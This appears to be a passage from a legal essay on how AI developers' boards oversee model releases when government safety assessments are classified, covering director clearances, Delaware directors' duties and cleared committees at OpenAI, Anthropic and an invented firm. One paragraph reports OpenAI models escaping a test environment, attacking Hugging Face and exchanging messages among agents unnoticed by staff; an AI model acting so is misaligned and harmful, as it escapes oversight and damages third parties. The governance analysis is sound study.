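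Musk reportedly lacked access to sensitive compartmented information and special access programmes. Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret* adds that he could not enter the facilities where staff did the classified work, and in many cases did not know what classified cargo his rockets were carrying. All of these accounts come from the *Journal*'s report, which relied on unnamed people. The Daily Beast notes that Musk's representatives did not respond to the newspaper. His access may have changed since then, as he later served as a senior adviser to the President.

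If the report was accurate, SpaceX did not necessarily break the contractor rules. Under those rules, a senior management official needs a clearance at the level of the facility clearance, which goes no higher than Top Secret, and agencies grant access to compartments separately. But it is hard to see how an official could stay fully informed about classified operations in a building he may not enter. SpaceX may have named another executive as the responsible official for those sites, but that executive would then need ultimate authority over a facility in a company that Musk controls.

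The gap in Musk's access does not appear to have hurt the launch business. Engineers can put a satellite into orbit without the chief executive knowing what it photographs, as long as they know its weight, size and destination. Releasing an AI model is different because the classified finding may be about the question the board is deciding. If an agency placed its assessment of a Grok model in a compartment, some of SpaceX's staff might know the result while the chair of its board did not.

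The prospectus says little about how the board would handle this. It warns that SpaceX could lose contracts if it or its employees fail to keep the necessary clearances, but that warning does not mention directors. The board will have eight members, an audit committee, and a committee for pay and nominations, and it may create other committees. Only holders of a special class of shares can remove Musk from the board or from his leadership posts, and Musk owns enough of those shares to elect most of the directors. So a better-informed director could not tell Musk what was in the assessment and could do little if he ignored a request for delay.

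The reported legal advice is relevant to other boards too. Executives may have good reasons not to apply for a director's clearance, but that choice determines what the director can know when voting, so the board should make it. To do so, the board can ask counsel whether the company has decided against an application and which decisions this will affect, without learning the private details.

### Directors who are not US citizens

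Many AI researchers and investors come from outside the United States, and a director without US citizenship cannot get an ordinary or temporary clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations provides only a limited access authorisation, which an agency may grant in rare cases when a foreign national has unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract and no suitable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the customer agency must approve it.

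This authorisation would rarely help a foreign director. It does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence information, nuclear weapons data or communications security, which rules out most briefings about foreign spies and the results of classified nuclear tests. A foreign director could use it to see the NSA's assessment of a model only if the assessment fell outside all of these categories and the government had approved its release to the director's home country. Even then, overseeing a company is not the kind of specialist contract work for which the authorisation exists.

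A foreign director can still serve on the board, but the company will usually exclude that person from classified information. The company should also check the export rules on unclassified technical data, which applied to foreign nationals in the June 2026 action against Anthropic. A director with both US and foreign citizenship may apply for a clearance like any other US citizen, although investigators will ask about the foreign ties.

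### Foreign owners and the boards they must accept

When a foreign investor owns part of a contractor, the government may want changes to the board. It considers a company under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company has to fill in a certificate about its foreign ties. Several American AI developers have taken money from funds owned by Gulf states, so these rules could affect them.

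The remedy depends mainly on how much power the foreign owner has. The table lists the main arrangements in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Arrangement | Foreign owner's power | Effect on the board | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | The board certifies every year that the owner has no access to classified information | None specified |
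| Security control agreement | Does not control the company but may have a seat on the board | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director | No limits |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority | The most sensitive categories usually require a separate finding that access serves the national interest |
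| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Owns the company but gives up its votes | Cleared US citizens approved by the government cast those votes and sit on the board | No limits |

Under a proxy agreement, the owner may keep a veto over a few major events, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. Otherwise the proxy holders run the company as though they owned the shares. A special security agreement leaves the owner more influence, but the company may have to wait longer for access to categories such as Top Secret or compartmented information.

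All of these agreements except the simple board resolution require the board to have a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, trustees or proxy holders, and any cleared directors who are also company officers. The facility security officer is the committee's principal adviser, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. The committee must make sure that the company promptly investigates security violations and reports them to the government.

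New outside directors of a foreign-owned contractor must be US citizens living in the country, with no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. They must also be cleared to the same level as the company's facility clearance. These rules don't apply to an American-owned contractor, whose chief executive may be the only director with a clearance. A foreign-owned contractor may therefore have a better system for independent oversight of secret work than an American-owned one whose technology is more dangerous.

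Andrew Verstein's *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) treats these boards as an exception to the usual principle that directors serve the shareholders, because the agreements put people on the board who must protect national security even when the owner would prefer otherwise. An AI company could voluntarily adopt this structure by choosing cleared directors with no ties to management and giving them a say over who runs security. It would also need to make them responsible for the safety of its models, because a government security committee exists to protect secrets and limit foreign owners' influence, and it could do both even if the company released an unsafe model.

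In Britain, a company that keeps Secret material on its own premises for a defence contract needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly known as List X status. It must name a board-level contact, who takes overall responsibility for security, and a security controller, who manages it. The American senior management official is often a director but does not have to be, so the British system is more certain to put someone responsible for security on the board. The other directors still depend on that one person. Citizenship requirements are also less strict in Britain, where a foreign national can sometimes obtain a clearance after several years of residence, although the government reserves some material for its own citizens.

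### Clearing every director, some of them or none

An American-owned company can try to clear its whole board, a few outside directors, or only the people the agency requires. Even under the last option, one director is usually cleared, because the chief executive tends to be both a director and the senior management official.

| Choice | Cost and delay | Who can serve | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
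| Clear every director | Highest; the slowest application holds up the whole plan | Few non-citizens, and nobody who refuses the vetting or fails it | Every director can question management, but all depend on the government for access |
| Clear some | Moderate; the board can start work before every application is finished | Anyone, as long as enough members can obtain a clearance | A few outsiders can check the chief executive, and the rest rely on them |
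| Clear none beyond those required | Lowest | Anyone the agency lets the company exclude | The chief executive may be the only director who knows |

The government normally pays for the background investigation, so most of the burden falls on the directors. They fill in a long questionnaire about their finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past addresses, and the checks continue for as long as they stay eligible. Some agencies also require a polygraph. A company employee, usually the facility security officer, checks that the questionnaire is complete. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids that employee to share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. Still, a director whose role is to supervise management may dislike giving such a form to someone who works for the chief executive.

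Delay is a bigger problem for a company that releases several models a year. In late 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret clearance, and between four and five months for a Secret one. These times change with the backlog, so counsel should ask for the latest figures before the board sets a date. The agency can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if it has found nothing worrying. A temporary Secret clearance does not give access to nuclear weapons data, and the office that controls a compartment decides whether to accept a temporary clearance.

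One slow application can also delay the company's facility clearance. According to the Defense Security Service's handbook, a company cannot get a final facility clearance until every person whom the agency requires to hold a clearance has one. This group does not include directors and officers who need a clearance only to work on a contract. Where the agency agrees, a company should classify its additional outside directors as needing clearance only for contract work, so that a problem with one director's application does not threaten the facility clearance.

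Clearing more directors gives the government more influence over the board, because an agency can suspend a clearance during a dispute with the company. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and he resigned about a week later. A cleared director of an AI developer might remember this when the board debates whether to sue the government. Excluded directors have no clearance to lose, which is a good reason to keep some on the board.

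Clearing the whole board is unlikely to be possible, because the contractor rules forbid a company from building up a "cache" of cleared employees. But if only the chief executive is cleared, he supervises himself on classified matters. For most developers, the best choice is probably to clear the chief executive and about three outside directors. A single outside director would have nobody independent to check her understanding with, while three can disagree with one another and carry on if one leaves.

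Halden AI, the invented developer preparing to release H4, has nine directors, and only the chief executive is cleared. Adding three former officials would be quickest, because an agency can often rely on an earlier investigation. But people who spent their careers in the same agencies may share those agencies' view of a threat, and perhaps none of them can judge a technical test of a model. Halden instead proposes a retired general, the chair and a software engineer who has never held a clearance. The general may be cleared within weeks, but the engineer might not be cleared until after H4's planned release.

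Halden has to exclude five directors, including a Canadian computer scientist who is its best judge of model behaviour. She can still examine all of the company's own cyber tests, so the board asks her to lead its questioning on those. To show that the three proposed directors have a need to know, Halden tells the agency in its application which contract each would help to oversee. It also arranges for their terms to end in different years. Because it is not allowed to keep a spare cleared director, it plans to choose each successor about a year before the seat becomes vacant.

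## What directors are entitled to know and whom they may rely on

The five directors whom Halden AI excludes from classified information will still vote on releasing H4, and shareholders can sue them over the result. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, also gives directors a strong right to see the company's information. Other states, such as Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, have their own rules, but their courts often consult Delaware's decisions.

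### A director's right to company information

In the leading case, Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder, OTK. In March 2013 OTK announced that it would nominate its own candidates for the board. The other directors then worked on a deal with investors that one of them controlled, and the company's lawyer told Kalisman that no deal was under consideration. On a Friday he received more than 450 pages of documents for meetings the next day, where his colleagues approved the deal over his objection. He sued and asked for the legal advice behind it, but the company claimed that the advice was privileged even against him.

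In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, largely agreed with Kalisman, a director who sought access to his company's legal advice. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster wrote that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered in nature". A company cannot choose which directors receive which information, and its directors are joint clients of its lawyers. The other directors feared that Kalisman would misuse the advice, but Laster held that this fear did not justify withholding it, because the company could sue him if he did misuse it.

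Laster based directors' right to information on their duty to protect the company. If the law holds directors responsible for a company, they need to be able to find out what it is doing. When only some directors hold security clearances, the others are still responsible for the company but lack some of the information they need to oversee it.

The opinion recognises three limits on the right, all of them stated for privileged legal advice:

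- A director may have agreed in advance not to receive certain information.
- The board may form a special committee openly, with the excluded director's knowledge, and the committee may keep its lawyers' advice to itself, at least while its work requires this.
- The company may withhold advice once it and the director are so plainly opposed that the director can no longer expect its lawyers to be acting for him.

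According to Taft's *Recent Restatement on Scope of Director Sharing of Company Information*, the Court of Chancery repeated the same limits in *Icahn Partners v. DeSouza* (2024).

### Which limit fits classified information

Open opposition does not apply here, because a director is not the company's opponent just because she is a Canadian citizen or would rather not fill in a questionnaire about her finances.

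A prior agreement could cover a new director who signs one before joining, but not a sitting director who later learns that a classified assessment exists. A board resolution excluding that director is no substitute for an agreement, because the director may have voted against it. Laster also noted that courts had not fully settled how far directors can sign away their right to information they need for their duties.

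A special committee is the closest match to a cleared committee, since both work openly and everyone knows who is on them. But boards usually form special committees to keep a director with a conflict of interest out of a negotiation or an investigation, and uncleared directors have no such conflict. Laster also left open how often a special committee must update the other directors, and whether it can still keep information from them after its work ends. A court might well expect a cleared committee to tell the other directors everything the secrecy rules allow.

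A better explanation is that the company does not need any of these limits, because they define what it may choose to withhold and it has no choice about a classified assessment. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a state rule gives way when nobody could obey both. If a Halden researcher showed the NSA's assessment to an excluded director because Delaware law entitles directors to information, the researcher would breach the nondisclosure agreement and might commit a crime. The assessment also probably is not company information, because it belongs to the government even when it is in Halden's safe.

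The legal basis for this override is untidy. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, War and National Defense, § 435* (2008), since renumbered, covers access to classified information by executive branch employees, not company directors. For directors, the override depends on the criminal statutes, the President's authority over national security information, and the agreement each holder of the information has signed. No published Delaware decision appears to address a director's demand for classified material, though a judge seems very unlikely to grant one.

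The override does not excuse Halden's own choice of which three directors to propose for clearance. Under *Kalisman*, a company may not choose which directors to inform. If management proposed only the directors who usually agree with it, an excluded director could argue that Halden, not federal law, had kept her uninformed. No court has tested that argument either. The board can protect itself by recording why it chose each candidate and by giving the excluded directors all unclassified information.

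### Relying on a committee, an officer or an expert

A director who cannot read a classified assessment has to rely on someone who has read it. Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on anyone else whom the company selected with reasonable care, on subjects they reasonably believe are within that person's expertise.

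This list does not include a fellow director acting alone. Suppose one of the three cleared directors on the board of nine wants to delay a release by a month because of a briefing she cannot describe. If the six uncleared directors accept her word, they may later have to argue that she counts as an expert whom the company selected with care. If the board has already made the three cleared directors a committee, the other six can rely on the committee's report, which is clearly on the list. The board should therefore form the committee before anyone attends a briefing.

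The NSA is not clearly on section 141(e)'s list either, because it is not part of the company and the company did not select it. The section may therefore not protect a director who relies directly on the agency's unclassified summary, though a court would probably still treat the summary as reasonable evidence. It is safer for the committee or an officer to review the summary and present it to the board in a report.

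*Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out that good faith is the hardest condition to judge. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the section does not protect blind reliance. The directors had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. *Reliance by Directors* (Atkins, 2014), a corporate lawyer's comment on a later case, argued that courts were applying the section in a way that gave even conscientious directors too little protection.

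The board can also avoid the problem of reliance by delegating the decision to a committee of cleared directors. Under section 141(c), a committee can exercise nearly all of the board's powers. In companies formed since July 1996, it cannot change the bylaws, or approve or recommend most matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. Neither limit covers the release of a model, so a cleared committee, which could legally have just one member, may decide whether to release H4, and uncleared directors would not have to vote.

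If a committee of cleared directors makes the decision, the other directors don't have to vote on evidence they cannot see, but the board also loses the votes of people who might have objected for good reasons based on public information. The excluded directors would still be responsible for overseeing the committee.

### Whether an uncleared director breaches her duty by voting

Suppose that Halden keeps the decision with the full board, which votes to release H4, and the model then causes serious harm. A shareholder who wants to hold the excluded directors responsible could argue as follows:

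1. The duty of care requires directors to learn all the material information that is reasonably available before they make a business decision, as Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* puts it.
2. The NSA's assessment of H4 was material to the release.
3. The assessment was reasonably available, because some of Halden's staff and directors had read it.
4. The excluded directors voted without knowing what it said.
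5. They therefore breached their duty of care.

The claim about availability is the easiest to attack. If a director can get a document only if somebody commits a crime, it is not reasonably available to her. The shareholder could reply that the board had lawful options, such as seeking more clearances months earlier, asking the agency for an unclassified summary, or leaving the decision to a cleared committee. This argument is stronger because it concerns something the directors could have changed.

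The directors' main defence is that they did not have to read the assessment themselves, just as they do not inspect a model's code or recount the company's cash. An excluded director could say that she studied Halden's own tests, that the cleared committee recommended release, and that section 141(e) protects her reliance on the committee. A court would probably accept this in an ordinary case. Courts treat only gross negligence as a breach of the duty of care. Delaware also allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for such a breach, and most large companies' charters do so.

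The defence is weaker when the director cannot check the basis of the recommendation the way she could check an accountant's advice. She can perhaps find out how long a classified briefing lasted and whether anyone with technical knowledge attended, but not whether the committee drew the right conclusion. Section 141(e) expressly requires expertise only from outsiders, so she may rely on a committee of non-specialists. But it would be hard to show good faith if she knew that nobody on the committee could understand the test. This could happen at Halden, where the software engineer may not be cleared in time, leaving the retired general and the chair to interpret a technical result.

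Conflicting evidence makes reliance harder to defend. Suppose H4 does badly on Halden's own cyber tests, but the committee recommends release and cannot explain why its conclusion differs from the test results. A director who votes for release is relying on a conclusion that she has a specific reason to doubt.

The directors are probably most exposed to liability if the committee recommends delay and they vote for release anyway. They could say they relied on management's recommendation, but they would have known colleagues with more information disagreed with it. It would be safer to postpone the vote briefly while the directors ask the agency what else they can be told.

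No published decision seems to address a director who relied on advice whose basis the law forbade her to see. The nearest cases involve advice from bankers, lawyers and accountants, whom the directors could have questioned.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

Delaware directors also have a continuing duty, named after the 1996 case *Caremark*, to make sure that warnings about the company's main risks reach them. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly fail to monitor it. Courts treat a breach as disloyalty, so the charter clause that protects careless directors does not apply. Courts also describe a *Caremark* claim as possibly the hardest claim in company law for a shareholder to win.

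For years, shareholders who sued directors for failures of oversight nearly always lost. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Leo Strine let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014 alone, but the board's minutes for that year recorded no discussion of listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that regulators had inspected the plants. Strine replied that meeting regulatory requirements did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety.

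Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Boeing's board had five standing committees. One, the Special Programs committee, oversaw classified work, but none was responsible for aeroplane safety. After the first crash killed 189 people, the chief executive waited a week before emailing the directors and told them the aircraft was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional. Zurn criticised the board for accepting safety reports that arrived only when managers chose to send them and contained only good news.

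Both rulings came early in the lawsuits, when judges assume that the shareholders' factual claims are true. The Boeing case settled before trial for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported.

A court would probably treat model safety as central to the business of an AI developer that depends on one family of models, because such a developer is more like a company that makes only ice cream than a conglomerate. *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy* (2026) goes further and argues that the *Caremark* duty turns national security risks from outside a company into obligations of its board. Courts have not adopted that theory for AI.

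A board can have a reporting system even when some of the information is secret. It can require cleared staff to report to the cleared committee before every release, and require the committee to tell the full board that it has reviewed the reports. By the reasoning in *Marchand*, taking part in the government's own review of a model would not replace such a system. Directors without clearance may also hear only good news, even if nobody intends it, because the worrying results are classified and the reassuring ones are not.

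The duty to act on warnings affects cleared and uncleared directors differently. Liability requires bad faith, so a director must have known that she was neglecting her duty. A cleared director could therefore be liable for knowingly ignoring an assessment that her uncleared colleagues had never heard of. Clearing only some directors may also make it harder for shareholders to sue on the company's behalf over an ignored warning. They usually have to show that the board cannot judge the claim impartially, often because most of the directors could themselves be liable. That is difficult if only three of nine directors knew of the warning.

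The law is less clear when a cleared director asks for a delay and cannot give a reason. The other directors then know that something may be wrong, but not what. Courts have not decided whether such a warning is enough to require action. Directors would be wise to assume that it is, and at least to ask the agency for permission to hear more.

### The added duty of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and the public benefit named in its charter. A classified cyber assessment may well concern harm to people affected by a release. A director who can't see the assessment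 may therefore know exactly what a delay would cost the shareholders but have only a vague idea of the harm it would prevent.

Section 365 also protects directors who make such decisions. They satisfy their duties if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. A student lender short of cash had accepted financing that could raise two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) explains that the court did not require the directors to seek only the best price for shareholders, and dismissed the claims under section 365.

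*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises directors to take reasonable steps to inform themselves about each of the interests they must balance. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* challenged only the financial side of the decision, so the court did not have to decide how much directors must know about the other interests. Courts have not decided whether a release decision is "informed" when some of the directors making it could not lawfully see the evidence of harm. A report from a cleared committee would presumably help, but section 365 contains no provision on reliance.

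Few people could bring such a case. The directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people a model might harm. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. In a private developer valued at $100 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $2 billion. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance is not considered to have acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purpose of the charter's protection against damages. The balancing duty therefore gives a public benefit corporation's directors more reason to care about a classified finding but adds little to their risk of being sued over it.

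### Screening agreements

When they join a board, some directors agree not to receive certain information. For example, an investor who also owns part of a competitor might agree not to see product plans. Such screening agreements can let the director withdraw from the screen and read the material if her duties come to require it, a provision often called a "fiduciary out".

This exit does not work for classified material, because ending a private agreement does not give a director clearance or a need to know. Perkins Coie's *Handling Divergent Interests of Directors By the Book* (2022) gives an example of a different exit, for a nominee who is not a US citizen. She agrees to have no access to the company's classified information, and to resign immediately if the company's lawyers advise that directors need it to fulfil their duties.

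Resigning spares the director a choice between her duties and the secrecy rules, but it leaves the board without her when the decision may matter most. A lawyer also has to judge that the information has become necessary, and could hardly do so without a clearance and access to it. Her departure might reveal that something serious had happened, because a public company normally has to announce a director's resignation within four business days.

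This kind of clause would be a poor choice for Halden because it could force out the Canadian computer scientist, who leads the board's questioning on the company's cyber tests, just before the vote on H4. Halden instead agrees with her that she will take no part in a decision if the cleared committee finds that it depends mainly on classified evidence. The board delegates such decisions to the committee in advance under section 141(c). She keeps her seat and can question management about the unclassified tests before she steps aside. A court might still ask whether she has given up too much of her role, since *Kalisman* did not decide that question, but the delegation gives Halden a firmer legal basis than a private agreement alone.

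## Setting up a cleared committee

Halden AI has promised that a cleared committee will take some release decisions on the board's behalf. The board still has to settle who sits on the committee, what it may do without the full board and what happens if its members cannot get access in time. The board sets these rules in a charter, a short document that it adopts and can amend. Defence contractors' boards have used committees for classified work for years, and some of them publish the charters.

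### Two contractors' charters

Lockheed Martin, one of the biggest US defence contractors, last amended its *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) on October 9. Cubic, a much smaller company that makes defence and transport systems, has an undated charter titled *Classified Business Oversight Committee*.

| | Lockheed Martin | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At least three independent directors with clearances, one of them from the audit committee; no officers or employees | Directors, with executives in up to a third of the seats; an independent director as chair; clearances "may be necessary or desirable" |
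| Subjects | Strategy, operations and finances of classified business; security of staff, data, sites and suppliers; effect of new technology on classified programmes | Strategy, operations and finances of classified business; programmes with unusual risks; policies for classified work that differ from the company's ordinary ones |
| Powers | Investigate anything within its remit; pay for advisers; whatever else the board delegates | Make recommendations; hire advisers; whatever else the board prescribes |
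| Meetings | At least two a year, partly without management | As often as the committee thinks necessary |
| Reports to the board | Every action, at the next board meeting, as far as classification allows | Regular reports from the chair |
| Stated limits | Does not plan audits or vouch for the accounts; no duty to hold continuous access to special programmes | Does not plan audits or vouch for the accounts; special programmes may restrict what members can see |

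Lockheed Martin's charter is stricter about who may serve. Heather Wilson, a former Secretary of the Air Force, chairs the committee. The other members are John Aquilino, a retired admiral, and John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington, who had business careers. The charter requires "appropriate security clearance credentials" but does not specify a level, so membership alone does not show which programmes any of the four can see today. The seat for an audit committee member is useful because losses on secret contracts still appear in the company's accounts, as Lockheed Martin's own losses on classified programmes have.

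An executive who runs a secret programme can explain it better than anyone, which may be why Cubic admits executives, but such a member helps to supervise her own work. Delaware law lets a board delegate its powers only to committees of directors, so a mixed committee could study a release and give advice but probably could not make a binding decision. OpenAI's first safety committee, in 2024, had four directors and five staff members, so it would not have met even Cubic's requirement that directors fill two-thirds of the seats. A developer that wants its head of security at every meeting can invite her without giving her a vote.

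The reporting clause would cause more trouble at an AI company than at a contractor. Lockheed Martin's committee reports each action to the board only as far as classification allows, and the board may then change most of what the committee has done. The board can therefore have the right to overturn an action that it isn't allowed to hear about. This seldom matters while the committee mostly reviews budgets and inspections. But if an AI company's committee stopped a release, the uncleared directors would have to either accept the decision or reverse it without knowing the classified information behind it.

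Neither charter guarantees members access to everything. Under Lockheed Martin's, the company asks the government for access to a special programme when the committee needs it, and members don't have to maintain access in between. The government is unlikely to agree to standing access, because it limits the number of people in each programme. A contractor can usually wait for access, because a secret aircraft takes years to develop. But a developer may receive the NSA's assessment of a model only weeks before release, and a committee that first asks for access then will probably be too late.

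The charter requires the committee to assess how AI, autonomy and advanced computing affect classified programmes and customers' requirements. An AI developer has nearly the opposite problem of working out how classified information should affect a technology it sells mostly to the public.

### One customer or all of them

A contractor's classified programme usually has a single customer, who knows more about it than the contractor's board does. If the contractor's committee overlooks a flaw in a secret aircraft, the Air Force can still find it in its own tests, refuse delivery and demand repairs. Directors outside the committee mainly need to know whether the programme could lose money or damage the company's reputation. They can decide everything else on the agenda without knowing what the aircraft does.

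A classified finding about an AI model may concern a product sold to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra, a model the company was preparing to release, had met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could publish this because it had run the tests itself. If the only evidence had come from the NSA's classified benchmark, neither Astra's customers nor most of OpenAI's directors would have known. The NSA cannot refuse delivery on the customers' behalf because it is not the buyer, and Executive Order 14409 does not let it forbid the release.

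A developer's committee has a more demanding job than a contractor's. Two meetings a year are too few for a company that releases several models in that time. Its members also have to interpret tests of what a model can do, whereas contractors' committees mostly judge cost, schedule and security. And its work cannot be separated from the rest of the board's business, because the decision to release a model affects revenue, legal risk and public safety. Such separation worked badly at Boeing, whose board had a committee for classified programmes but none for the safety of its aeroplanes.

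An AI developer could adopt much of Lockheed Martin's charter almost unchanged: the exclusion of officers, the seat for an audit committee member, the sessions without management and the review of government security inspections. But neither contractor's charter includes a power to stop a product, so a developer has to find a model for that power elsewhere.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay product releases, a power it shares with the full board, though OpenAI did not design it to handle classified information. The committee gained this power in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, no longer had a seat.

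The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before materially changing this authority.

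Formally, the company's board therefore cannot simply reverse the committee's decisions, as Lockheed Martin's board can. In practice, though, the two OpenAI boards overlap heavily. OpenAI's *Our structure* stated after the restructuring that all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but most of them would also be its own directors.

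Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, he also receives everything the company shares with its directors about AI safety and security. That promise is stronger than most outside directors get, but it cannot give him access to classified information. It might not apply if an agency briefed one director privately, because the company would have shared nothing with its directors.

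The committee's current membership is only partly clear. In September 2024 the members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and Fortune (2025) still described a panel of four a year later. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) named the first three as members in June 2026. Its profile of Seligman did not mention the committee, though she may still have been a member. Paul Christiano joined in September.

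Of the members, Nakasone is the one outsiders are most likely to assume has a clearance. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, it described his years leading the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command but did not mention a current clearance. Even if he has one, he would need separate access to any classified assessment of an OpenAI model. If he got access, he would be judging the work of the agency he used to lead. Without it, he could use his experience to ask better questions but could not get answers about the classified part.

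Christiano's position is more unusual because he still works for the government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he recuses himself there from all model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI. So he can bring the committee a good understanding of how the government tests models, but he is not supposed to know how OpenAI's own models performed.

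Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony but notes that the dates and reasons remain unknown. It also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security".

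A veto also depends on what the committee hears. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Not For Private Gain, some OpenAI staff had noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand what it meant. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about this before the attack. As far as outsiders can tell, no secrecy rule would have kept the information from the committee, so classification would add to the difficulty part-time directors already have in learning about such problems.

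OpenAI could set up a cleared committee without clearing every member of its safety committee. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's subjects range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health, and most of this work does not require classified information. OpenAI could form a subcommittee of the members who have access to such information and let it use the committee's power to halt a release when the evidence is classified.

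### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, ordinarily decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release as a result. They send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

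The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the Trust approve the report, which may cover several models, not each release.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders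 and employees together overrule the Trust. These are powers over who governs the company, and using them to stop a particular model would be slow.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises what the prospectus discloses about releases. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies the model's ability to help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict it or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee model safety and security. By this account the committee has no veto of its own, although the full board could still order the chief executive to stop a release.

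The policy makes little provision for a classified finding. It allows the company to remove material from the public report, and from the version for ordinary staff, to comply with national security restrictions. It also commits the company to sharing the full report with at least 200 employees. The policy's "regular-clearance" staff have a company clearance, not a government one. A report that relied on the NSA's assessment could not lawfully go to all of those employees, or to uncleared directors and trustees. Where the policy requires approval by both the board and the Trust, Anthropic would need cleared people on both bodies or an unclassified summary that both could use.

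Anthropic would also have to clear directors beyond those a company normally clears. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chair of its board, Daniela Amodei, are siblings, co-founders and executives. If only those two directors had access, no director independent of management would see the finding.

### Advice, a veto or the decision itself

A board can let its cleared committee advise, veto or decide. An advisory committee studies the classified evidence and recommends what the board should do. A committee with a veto can stop or delay a release, but only the board can approve one. A committee with the power to decide can approve, delay or stop a release.

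A committee that only advises does the least damage to equality among directors. All nine directors vote, and those outside the committee can still contribute what they know about the model, the customers and the law. They can also rely on the committee's report, and Delaware law protects them if they do so in good faith. If the committee turns out to be foolish or timid, the board can ignore its advice.

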